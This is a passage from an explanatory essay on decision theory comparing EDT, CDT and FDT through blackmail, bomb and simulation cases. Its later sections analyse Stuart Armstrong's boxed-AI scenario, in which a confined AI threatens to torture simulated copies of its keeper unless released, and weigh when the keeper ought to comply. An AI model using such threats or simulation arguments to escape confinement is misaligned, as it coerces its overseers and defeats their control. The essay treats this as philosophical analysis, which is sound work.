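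The best reply seems to be to choose a policy before the letter arrives. If the homeowner does this, EDT itself favours refusing, because learning that she is the sort of person who pays would tell her nothing about termites and would lead her to expect to have less money. With termites in 1 percent of houses, the expected loss is $10,990 under a policy of paying and $10,000 under a policy of refusing. She would spend up to $990 to make sure that she could never pay. Before he saw any lights, John would likewise choose a policy of not paying, because his chance of torture is 50 percent under both policies.

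The difficulty comes once she has the letter, because EDT as usually understood requires her to use everything she knows, and given what she now knows, refusing would be terrible news. If she keeps to yesterday's policy anyway, she is adding updateless choice to EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein mention Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", which has a similar principle. Under it, an agent does roughly what she would have wanted, at the start of her life, to bind herself to do. They don't count its recommendation to one-box as managing the news.

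Without an addition of this kind, the homeowner can foresee that reading the letter would turn her against the policy she now prefers. Arntzenius argues that a rational agent's preferences shouldn't shift in a predictable direction just because she gets new evidence. She would follow the advice of a well-informed friend who shared her goals, so she should likewise trust her better-informed future self. A homeowner who follows EDT has good reason not to trust her future self, and would do well to have someone throw the letter away unopened.

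### What the choice changes in each case

After Death's warning, the agent is 99 percent likely to die whether she stays or flees, but the harm is still conditional. Death can kill her only if he is in the same city, so she improves her chances by making herself harder to predict. If the harm were unconditional, people who buy the coin would die as often as everyone else.

The termites are unconditional, but the letter makes them look like a punishment for refusing to pay. A homeowner who knows she will refuse can treat the letter as a free and reliable warning that her house is infested, so she should keep the $1,000 and call an exterminator.

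To check that payers and refusers have termites equally often, she needs the rates for everyone the predictor investigated, including those who never heard from him.

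## Step four: a threat made because of a prediction about you

Paying a blackmailer may prevent the harm, whereas paying the sender of the termite letter does nothing about the termites. But the blackmailer may have made the threat only because she predicted that she would be paid. Yudkowsky and Soares call their example of this "mechanical blackmail". An agent who faces this threat can save $999,000 by paying, but agents who would refuse rarely face it.

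### A program that its author cannot stop

The blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the blackmailer starts the program, she cannot stop it. The program also sends the agent a letter explaining all this.

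The blackmailer would like the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter. She predicts the agent perfectly. The letter has arrived. Should the agent pay?

The agent can't hope that the blackmailer is bluffing, because she can't stop the program. If she could, she would have good reason to do so after a refusal, since publication would ruin her too. The agent can also be sure that paying will work, because the program will then stop automatically.

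Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described a forerunner, "counterfactual blackmail", in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The victim is an AI system that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and it can be deactivated only if the system pays $100 million within that time. The researcher is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if the system is almost certain to pay.

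### The same choice worked out twice

Suppose first that the agent starts from the fact that she has the letter. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. The harm difference is 1. Followers of CDT pay because paying causes the program to stop, and followers of EDT pay because learning that they had paid would be much better news.

Now suppose that she chooses a policy before the blackmailer has predicted anything. Let e be the error rate, the probability that the blackmailer wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse is going to pay. Assume that she never makes the opposite mistake, so that everyone who would pay gets a letter. The expected losses are then

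Policy of paying: $1,000

Policy of refusing: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy if e × $1,000,000 is less than $1,000, so e must be below 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.0009, which gives a policy of refusing an expected loss of 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, $100 less than the loss from paying.

| Error rate | Expected loss from a policy of refusing | Expected loss from a policy of paying | Better policy |
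|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

(Yudkowsky and Soares write that a follower of FDT would pay if the error rate were 0.011 percent. They probably meant 0.11 percent, since refusing is much cheaper at the figure they give.)

The threshold of 0.001 is again c/H, the price divided by the harm. Before the prediction, the two policies differ in their probability of harm by e, because payers never suffer the harm and refusers suffer it only when the blackmailer makes a mistake. If the letter is taken as given, the difference is 1.

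In Soares and Fallenstein's case, the researcher demands two thirds of what the virus would cost, so refusing is the better policy even if the researcher wrongly releases the virus on 60 percent of the systems that would refuse. If the demand were smaller, refusing would be better only with a lower error rate.

The blackmailer may also fail to threaten some people who would have paid. If she threatens a proportion s of payers and a proportion e of refusers, a policy of paying costs s × c and a policy of refusing costs e × H. Refusing is better if e/s is less than c/H. Suppose an oracle is right about 99 percent of payers and 99 percent of refusers. Payers lose $990 on average because it threatens 99 percent of them, and refusers lose $10,000 on average because it threatens 1 percent of them, so paying is much better. If the oracle is equally accurate about both groups, its accuracy has to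 exceed about 99.9 percent before refusing becomes better. In Newcomb's problem with the same sums, 50.05 percent was enough to favour one-boxing. FDT therefore recommends paying a small demand from a blackmailer who is merely good at predicting people, rather than refusing all blackmail. If some blackmailers send threats without predicting anything, e is higher still.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

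With an error rate of 0.0009, a follower of FDT refuses to pay even after the letter has arrived. She asks what her decision procedure should return for the input "I have been blackmailed". The blackmailer has already used a model of her to work out what it returns. If it returns "pay", the blackmailer will have foreseen this and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer will almost certainly have left her alone. She prefers that result, so she refuses.

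She takes the letter into account, because it determines which input she is choosing an output for. But she doesn't assume that she would have received it whatever she chose. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, she considers that if her action were different, she might have made different observations.

If the blackmailer is infallible, a policy of refusing costs the agent nothing, because she never gets a letter. A fallible blackmailer may send her one. She then knows that the prediction was wrong, that the program is running and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000, but she refuses anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by arguing that it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who makes such decisions.

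Suppose 100,000 people would refuse to pay and 100,000 would pay. At an error rate of 0.0009, the blackmailer sends letters to 90 of the refusers, who lose $90 million between them, and to all the payers, who lose $100 million. The refusers lose less as a group, but their entire loss falls on 90 people. A follower of FDT who receives a letter knows that she is one of the 90 and that she could avoid a $1 million loss by paying $1,000.

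An agent can also reach the same advice by choosing updatelessly, without accepting FDT's view of what depends on her decision. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a follower of CDT who had to build an agent to face counterfactual blackmail would build one that refuses, because building it causes the researcher to predict a refusal. An updateless follower of CDT keeps to the policy she would have chosen before the researcher made the prediction, so she refuses too.

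The two ideas give different results in Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem. The researcher steals the AI system's original source code, and the system then gets a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher takes this chance into account. A system that follows CDT won't modify itself to refuse payment, because it reasons that the researcher's prediction comes from the old code, which no change made now can affect. If the researcher predicts payment, the virus will be released anyway, and a system that refuses to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such a system might spend $49 million to avoid the modification. The researcher can work all this out from the old code, and so releases the virus.

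If the system instead treats the old code and its present reasoning as the same calculation, it will modify itself. It expects the researcher to find that the old code leads to the same modification, and therefore to refusal. An updateless version of CDT isn't enough for this, because it still holds fixed what the researcher finds in the old code.

### Paying $1 to escape ruin

Schwarz reviewed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He calls the paper's advice about blackmail "insane". Suppose an agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT could be blackmailed. The agent is certain that she will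 never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter future threats.

Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. She probably wouldn't have received the threat if she were the kind of person who refuses, but he can't see how this is relevant now that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

A commenter named James correctly replied that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, FDT recommends paying when the error rate is above one in a million. Schwarz answered that he needs only one sufficiently reliable blackmailer, and that one is easy to imagine. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in ten million, a policy of refusing has an expected loss of 10 cents, while a policy of paying costs $1. FDT then recommends that the unlucky refuser accept ruin because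 the policy of refusing saves refusers 90 cents on average.

Lowering the price makes the refusal look more foolish, but it also makes such refusals rarer, because the blackmailer has to predict more accurately before FDT recommends refusing. This rarity will matter to people who judge the policy but not to those who judge the act, since the agent is already in the rare case. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

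### An agent with pride

Being someone who refuses blackmail does seem useful, and Schwarz agrees that this needs explaining. Similar situations have probably come up often in human evolution, so one might expect natural selection to have favoured people who refuse. He answers that selection could have produced such people by changing what they want, without changing how they choose.

Suppose the agent is proud and would rather bring the blackmailer down with her than give in. In mechanical blackmail, refusing costs her $999,000 more than paying. If bringing the blackmailer down is worth more than that to her, refusing has the best effects, and CDT recommends it even after the letter has arrived. A blackmailer who can predict this will leave her alone, so she gets the protection that FDT is meant to provide without having to reason as if the letter might not have come.

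James objected that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. That seems right as far as it goes. Refusing isn't rational for an agent who cares only about money just because a prouder person would refuse. She still has to decide what to do about the letter, and Schwarz says she should pay.

An agent proud enough to refuse at an error rate of 0.09 percent will also refuse at 1 percent, where the policy of refusing costs $9,000 more. By her own standards, satisfying her pride is worth the loss, but somebody designing an agent to keep as much money as possible wouldn't give it that pride. Schwarz claims only that, in a world like ours, he would build a successful agent by giving a follower of CDT some concern for others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never arises.

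### The bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left costs nothing, but if there is a bomb in it, she will slowly burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the prediction was that she would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see a bomb in Left, along with a note explaining that the predictor expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

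| | Bomb in Left | Left is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | She burns to death | She loses nothing |
| Take Right | She loses $100 | She loses $100 |

Followers of CDT and EDT take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes Left and burns. A policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 every time. Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent considers burning to death worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

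MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any plausible decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state of the world she is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most utility. He adds that a similar principle would cover near certainty, in case someone objects that nobody should ever be completely certain of such things.

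The example needs one repair, because MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If she saw an empty box, she took it, and the predictor learned nothing about what she would do on seeing a bomb. A follower of FDT who sees a bomb can then take Right like everyone else. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* fixes this by stipulating that the predictor worked out what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. With that change, FDT does recommend taking Left and burning.

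Several defenders of FDT accept this verdict. In a reply to MacAskill, Demski compares the agent to a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and now complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter, Vaniver, says condemning the agent is like calling airline passengers fools for boarding a plane that later crashed. Both think we should judge the agent's choice by the probabilities that held before the prediction.

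These comparisons support having the policy more than carrying it out. The gambler can't take back the bet and the passengers can't get off the plane, but the agent can still take Right. A defender of FDT has to explain why the agent shouldn't, given that she now knows what will happen.

Vaniver's other example comes closer to doing this. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin that wins her $2 or loses her $1. Either side can refuse to pay, and the predictor pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or 50 cents. But once she has lost, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep her dollar. The predictor foresees this and never pays her, so the bet is worth nothing to her. Other commenters make the same point with Parfit's driver in the desert. Once rescued, the agent is certain that paying the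 driver will only cost her $1,000, so anyone who thinks she should pay must reject Guaranteed Payoffs.

That is a serious problem for the principle, though a critic can accept it and say the agent should keep her money in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may want to pay the driver partly for moral reasons, because he saved the agent's life. If so, the example is weaker evidence about what is rational for someone who cares only about money and survival.

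One commenter thinks Bomb is persuasive because of how people react to tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 along with one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death, although they take much larger risks every day. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes the example less horrifying, but the agent would still be knowingly choosing to lose $1,000 when she could lose $100.

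The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a case to which the comparison with gambling doesn't apply. Everyone in the world falls asleep. A predictor with an accuracy of 99.9 percent predicts who would cut off their own leg thirty years after waking, for no further benefit, and wakes only those people. According to FDT, the people who wake up should cut off a leg when the time comes. The follower of FDT in Bomb is extremely unlucky to face a mistaken prediction, but here the predictor was right, as he usually is. The case is Parfit's desert with a greater loss and a longer delay. Someone who pays the driver because she would otherwise still be in the desert seems to have the same reason to cut off her leg.

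### Whether to hold the letter fixed

The two sides agree on nearly all the facts of mechanical blackmail. The agent has the letter, the program is running, and refusing will cost her $1,000,000. They also agree that blackmailers of this kind seldom threaten people who would refuse. They disagree about whether the relevant harm difference is 1, which she calculates by holding the letter fixed, or 0.0009, which she calculates by letting the letter vary with her answer.

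*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics overlook that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. But MacAskill can accept that the predictor's simulation depended on the agent's procedure. He denies that this gives the agent a reason to burn once she can see the bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has no advantage here, because followers of both CDT and FDT imagine impossible things. When a follower of CDT imagines choosing differently, she keeps the prediction as it was, so if the predictor is infallible, she is imagining a mistake that can't happen. A follower of FDT keeps the prediction accurate, so she imagines seeing something other than what she saw. They conclude that the only difference is practical, since followers of FDT receive fewer threats.

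Schwarz doesn't accept the comparison. A fallible predictor can make a mistake, so the agent could act differently while the prediction stays the same. He also finds it odd that FDT favours refusing on the grounds that the agent would then probably not have been blackmailed, since without blackmail she has no demand to refuse. In ordinary English, "if I refused" is about situations in which the speaker refuses. Schwarz therefore advises defenders of FDT to say that the agent should consider what would be the case if FDT recommended refusing, rather than what would happen if she refused.

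Demski thinks the verdict in Bomb doesn't require any strange suppositions. If one describes the problem as a single-player game that begins before the prediction, the strategy with the best expected result from the beginning is to take Left. Game theorists often also require a strategy to be best from every later point the player might reach, which rules out taking Left in front of a visible bomb. The dispute is then about whether a rational plan has to meet this extra requirement.

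This helps FDT only when it can choose from an earlier point. In retro blackmail, the researcher already has the source code when the system first gets a chance to change itself. To justify refusing from there, the system has to treat the old code's output as depending on its present decision, and work out what the researcher would have found if the system's procedure had given a different answer.

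### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

If the agent's procedure in fact returns "refuse", that output is logically necessary, so she has to suppose a mathematical falsehood to evaluate paying. Schwarz has three worries about this.

He starts with how mathematicians use false suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the agent reasons like this, she can conclude both that the blackmailer would have sent a letter if her procedure had returned "pay" and that he would not have, so the supposition doesn't help her choose.

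Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still obey the standard rules while she supposes that her procedure returns "pay". She presumably remains certain of the basic truths of arithmetic, which logically imply that it returns "refuse". The rules forbid being certain of a valid argument's premises while rejecting its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that James Joyce's theorem about rational preference applies to FDT, but that theorem assumes that probabilities still obey the standard rules after the agent makes a supposition.

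The remaining worry is how much else changes when the agent supposes that FDT gives different advice. For example, FDT might recommend refusing in one problem and paying in another. If she supposes that it recommends paying in the first, should she assume that its advice in the second stays the same? If not, FDT could favour an act in one problem because of the benefits of acting differently in an unrelated one.

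Schwarz uses a case about having children to show how far the supposition can reach. The agent knows that having children would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT had recommended against having children, she would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. One commenter objected that her father can't have faced the same choice unless his existence also depended on it. Schwarz replied that the agent only needs evidence that he did. The case is obscure enough that it is hard to say what FDT recommends, which is a problem for a theory that relies on such suppositions.

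Soares and Fallenstein ran into the problem with false suppositions when they tried to state the theory as an algorithm. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each one. It works well in retro blackmail, where the best outcome is that no blackmail takes place. The algorithm finds a proof that refusing leads to that outcome, so it selects the policy of refusing. But it can go wrong when it evaluates a simple program that always chooses "low", even though "medium" and "high" would pay more. The algorithm can prove that this program never chooses "medium". Anything follows from the false statement that it does, including that it gets the highest payoff. The algorithm may then identify "medium" as the program's best option, although "high" pays more. Soares and Fallenstein show that the error doesn't arise when the algorithm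 evaluates its own choices, but they admit that it isn't clear whether questions about such suppositions are meaningful.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic and call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true, and people can often tell how their choices bear on someone else's predictions. The agent needs only an answer about this blackmailer's prediction, not a general theory of impossible suppositions. This reply is reasonable while she is still working out what to do, but less convincing once she knows that FDT recommends refusing, because she then has to suppose something she knows to be false.

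Demski partly answers the worry about probabilities by pointing to logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring the agent to see all their consequences. But Demski says it has so far produced only something close to EDT's conditional probabilities, and calls defining FDT's suppositions a grave problem. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that using ordinary conditional probabilities would turn FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Learning that her procedure returns "smoke" would be evidence that the agent has the harmful gene, so she would abstain from smoking, the result FDT was supposed to avoid.

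It is also unclear when a prediction counts as depending on the agent's procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators are doing the same calculation if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, and different ones if it has the same meaning. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which calculation a physical object performs until somebody interprets its output. One reply is that the calculators' outputs match perfectly once we translate the signs, and that this is all the dependence FDT needs. That seems adequate for calculators, but the reasoning of a blackmailer who relies on a rough sketch of the agent's character doesn't match hers as closely.

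How the blackmailer makes her prediction can affect what the agent should do with the letter. If she writes only to Scots, because Scots usually pay, her prediction is like one based on eye colour. It doesn't depend on how the agent reasons, so a Scottish follower of FDT should pay. If the blackmailer has instead studied the agent's reasoning closely enough, the agent should refuse. Some blackmailers know only a little about how the agent thinks, and FDT doesn't yet have a rule for deciding how much of their prediction to treat as depending on the agent.

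Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who refuses in this situation". Some possible agents refuse and others don't, so an agent of either kind can suppose this without contradicting mathematics. She could then compare an expected loss of $900 with one of $1,000 without imagining that a calculation came out differently. This wouldn't persuade Schwarz to refuse, because the agent would still be counting the letters that agents who refuse don't receive, although she has already received one.

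## Step five: could you be inside the oracle's simulation?

A blackmailer who predicts perfectly must find out what the agent would do with the letter. One way is to build a detailed model of her, show it the letter and see what it does. If the model is good enough, it too will think it is a person who has just opened a letter and must decide whether to pay. An agent holding a letter therefore can't be sure whether she is the person or the model.

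A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when you are. The agent may know that the world contains one person and one simulation of her, and exactly what each sees, without knowing which one she is.

### Why an accurate oracle might need a copy

Almost anything can sway a choice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), notes that someone could choose between one box and two by counting the letters in the name of an obscure childhood friend. He thinks a predictor who can reliably foresee that choice must have a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person. In Neal's similar examples, a memory happens to surface while the participant is deliberating, or her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To be right 99.99 percent of the time, the predictor would have to simulate both her thoughts and the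 room she is sitting in.

A less accurate oracle doesn't need to simulate you. Neal favours taking both boxes in his realistic experiments, where the predictor only sorts people into categories. Participants therefore have no reason to think they are simulations.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a threat that depends entirely on this kind of doubt. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise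 it will torture him.

The Force can't reach the real Dr. Evil, so he has nothing to fear if he knows who he is. But Elga argues that he no longer knows this. He is sure that two people are in exactly his state of mind, and that one of them, Dup, has false memories of a life as Dr. Evil. He can't tell from his memories which one he is. Elga concludes that he should think each equally likely, and surrender. If he is Dup, surrendering saves him from torture and he loses nothing, but if he is Dr. Evil, he gives up his plans. At even odds, he should surrender if torture would be worse for him than giving up the plans.

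Elga's general principle, Indifference, is that a person should give equal probability to two situations if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. The first condition means that the principle applies only when she is dividing her confidence between individuals who both exist. So it doesn't imply, absurdly, that ordinary people should give even odds to being brains in vats, because a world in which they are brains in vats is a different world from one in which they aren't.

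### A coin and a coma

Elga argues for the principle with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he is asleep, and in the morning both Al and the duplicate wake up in the same state of mind. Elga adds a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. He makes three claims about whoever wakes up:

- He should be 10 percent confident of heads.
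- He should still be 10 percent confident if he learns that he is Al.
- He should still be 10 percent confident if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Let a be his probability that he is Al. The third claim then says that

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

and the only solution is a = 1/2.

To support this claim, Elga imagines that the researchers use the coin to decide who wakes up. After heads they wake Al and leave the duplicate in a coma, and after tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, as the third claim supposes. Elga says that this person has learned nothing about the coin since the night before, so he should still be 10 percent confident of heads. If he trusted his memories instead, he would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads.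 Al could foresee this conclusion before going to sleep, and would know that it had a 90 percent chance of being wrong.

The equation also shows how much the third claim assumes. Someone who thinks he is 90 percent likely to be Al will be 50 percent confident of heads if he wakes in the coma case. He will reject Elga's 10 percent for the same reason that he rejects even odds of being Al. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) points out that the laws of probability don't imply Indifference by themselves, so an argument for it needs a further assumption. Elga assumes that Al learns nothing about the coin by waking up.

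Weatherson (2005) denies this in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, with the example of a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, so she thinks the probability that he rolled a two is one sixth. She knows nothing about horses and has no definite opinion about whether horse two will win. Then she hears Mack celebrating. She now knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse two won, and her opinion about the die may become as vague as her opinion about the horse. In the same way, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

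Weatherson thinks Elga mistakes ignorance for knowledge of the odds. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same precise probability, but Dr. Evil has no idea who he is. Weatherson would let him give both hypotheses the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of a single precise probability.

Indifference also causes trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. In Weatherson's story, Dr. Evil makes endless copies of a woman called Morgan and wipes every copy's memory every fifty years, forever. He writes each copy's serial number on her left leg and the number of times he has wiped her memory on her right leg, both in invisible ink. Whatever the left number is, only finitely many numbers are no larger than it, and infinitely many are larger, so Indifference requires her to be certain that the right number is larger. The same reasoning starting from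 the right leg makes her certain of the opposite, that the left number is at least as large. Weatherson doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, and the problem doesn't arise for an oracle with a finite computer.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further, arguing that no way of dividing one's confidence between Dr. Evil and Dup is rationally required. When someone wakes up without a clock, a physical process has determined when they woke, and their probabilities can reflect how that process works. But no physical process selects which of the two men a person will be. Both men exist, and there is no further physical fact for a probability to describe. Adlam thinks the odds someone accepts in such cases just reflect their goals. If Dr. Evil wants both men in his position to do well on average, he will act as if the odds are even, but if he cares only about the plans of the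 man on the moon, he can ignore the message.

Adlam is right that nothing physical selects one of them. But this answer is unsatisfying to someone reading the message, who may be in agony in ten minutes and wants to know how likely that is.

### An AI that wants to leave its box

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong published a version in which the threat comes from an AI confined to a computer. Its keeper, Dave, talks to it through a text screen. The AI tells him that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and make each one relive his last five minutes. It will torture every copy that decides not to release it, for a thousand subjective years. Then it asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

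The blog post *The Hour I First Believed*, written for April Fools' Day, calls this "simulation capture" and changes one detail. In its version, the AI made a million copies of Dave five minutes ago, and they are all hearing the threat now. By Indifference, Dave has only one chance in 1,000,001 of being the real keeper. If he is a copy, refusing will cause him to be tortured. Even a selfish follower of CDT should therefore agree to release the AI, unless he thinks releasing it would be about a million times worse for him than torture.

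In Armstrong's wording, the copies are created only if the real Dave refuses. This makes CDT unstable, as in Death in Damascus. Suppose the copies always choose as he does. If Dave expects to refuse, he is almost certainly a copy and should agree. But if he expects to agree, there are no copies, so he must be the real Dave and can refuse without danger to himself.

### Torture whatever the answer

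A forum reply to Armstrong proposed a nastier threat. If the keeper refuses, the AI will create many simulated beings, have the same conversation with each, and torture them all whether they say yes or no.

| | She is the real keeper | She is a simulated being |
|---|---|---|
| She says yes | The AI goes free and creates nobody | The AI tortures her |
| She says no | The AI stays in and tortures N others | The AI tortures her |

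Saying yes can't protect the person who says it, because no answer can help a simulated being and the real keeper is safe from torture whatever she says.

EDT may still favour releasing the AI. Suppose the simulated beings answer as the real keeper does. If the agent says no, the real keeper said no, and N of the N + 1 individuals in her position are simulated. By Indifference, her chance of being simulated is N/(N + 1), which is one half for a single copy and 99.9999 percent for a million. If she says yes, the real keeper said yes, so the AI never created anybody and she must be the real keeper. The harm difference under EDT is therefore N/(N + 1), and she should release the AI unless that would be worse for her than almost certain torture.

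Releasing the AI is like paying the sender of the termite letter. Her answer is excellent evidence about whether she is in danger, but it doesn't change the danger. If she released the AI, she would only learn that she had never been in the box.

A follower of CDT notices that her answer has effects only if she is the real keeper. In that case, saying no keeps the AI in and causes the torture of N copies. If she cares only about herself, she has no reason to say yes. If she also cares about the copies, she should compare their suffering with the harm of releasing the AI. Her probability of being the real keeper doesn't affect this comparison, because her answer can cause either harm only if she is. With a million copies, she should say yes if she minds the torture of one copy more than a millionth as much as the AI's release. She would then be giving in to protect the copies, rather than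 because she might be one herself.

### When CDT takes one box

In Newcomb's problem, the simulation can affect the real participant. Neal supposes that the predictor is nearly perfect and works by running a conscious simulation of her. While she is deliberating, she has an even chance of being the real participant or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B for the real participant. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is

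0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT also favours one box, by about $999,000. The figure is twice as large because EDT also counts her choice as evidence about the other participant's choice.

Many people find one-boxing more attractive the closer the predictor gets to perfect, and Neal thinks this has given EDT support it doesn't deserve. If only a conscious simulation could predict that accurately, CDT also recommends one-boxing in the cases where it seems most obviously right.

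The argument requires the simulation to care about the real participant. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off once the simulation has chosen, so the simulation will never spend the money. If the participant wouldn't care about the real participant were she the simulation, she should decide as if she were real, and CDT again tells her to take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure that she isn't the real participant.

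He also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority. Suppose that the participant and all three simulations take one box with probability p, each randomising separately. Box B is then full with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Taking both boxes occasionally gains the real participant $1,000, while a single simulation that does so is outvoted by the other two. Expected winnings are highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which makes p about 0.99983. She gains only eight cents on average compared with always taking one box, but this shows that her copies needn't all do the same thing.

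### The oracle's timer again

Neal's reasoning extends to threats, though he doesn't discuss them and the sums below are not his. Suppose the oracle demanding $1,000 made its prediction by simulating the agent, and started its timer if the simulation refused.

| | She is real | She is the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | She loses $1,000 | The oracle starts no timer |
| Refuse | She keeps $1,000 | The oracle starts the timer, and the real agent loses $1,000,000 |

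At even odds, CDT favours paying by $499,500, whereas without the simulation it favoured refusing. If s is her probability of being the simulation, paying is better when s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, so s only has to exceed 1/1,001. If the oracle goes by the majority of three simulations, she should refuse about one time in 6,000.

The result is different in mechanical blackmail, because the blackmailer sends a real letter only if the simulation pays. Suppose the simulation always matches the agent. If she expects to pay, there will be one simulated letter and one real one, and she is equally likely to be holding either. Paying saves $999,000 if her letter is real, while refusing would save the real agent $1,000 if it is simulated. CDT therefore favours paying by $499,000. But if she expects to refuse, the real agent will never get a letter, so she must be the simulation.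 CDT then favours refusing, because that stops the blackmailer from sending the real agent a letter.

Both expectations confirm themselves, although agents who refuse end up $1,000 better off than agents who pay. This fits a general result. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, an agent can have beliefs about being simulated that let CDT endorse the policy that looks best in advance, though CDT may endorse other policies too. The method can fail if a tiny change in the agent's probability of choosing an act makes the prediction jump.

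In MacAskill's bomb example, the predictor simulated the agent, so if the simulation also saw a bomb, she can't be certain that the bomb in front of her is real. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs then doesn't apply, because it requires her to be certain of her situation. If she expects to take the left-hand box, she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking it will spare the real agent both the bomb and the $100 fee. She may still experience the explosion herself if the simulation runs that far.

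### Can the oracle run the simulation?

Nobody today can measure or simulate a brain in nearly enough detail. Neal adds that a perfect copy is impossible even in principle, because quantum physics rules out duplicating a physical state without disturbing it. A rougher copy might still choose as the original does, but he suspects that for some people it often wouldn't, because their decisions depend on small details of memory and timing. A program on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to copy exactly, but the standard problem is about people.

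Armstrong's AI knows Dave only through a text screen, so it can hardly have learned everything he remembers about his childhood. If Dave remembers his childhood in detail, and the AI couldn't have invented those memories, he has some evidence that he isn't one of its copies. The AI also gains nothing by torturing anyone after he has refused, unless it expects to make more threats.

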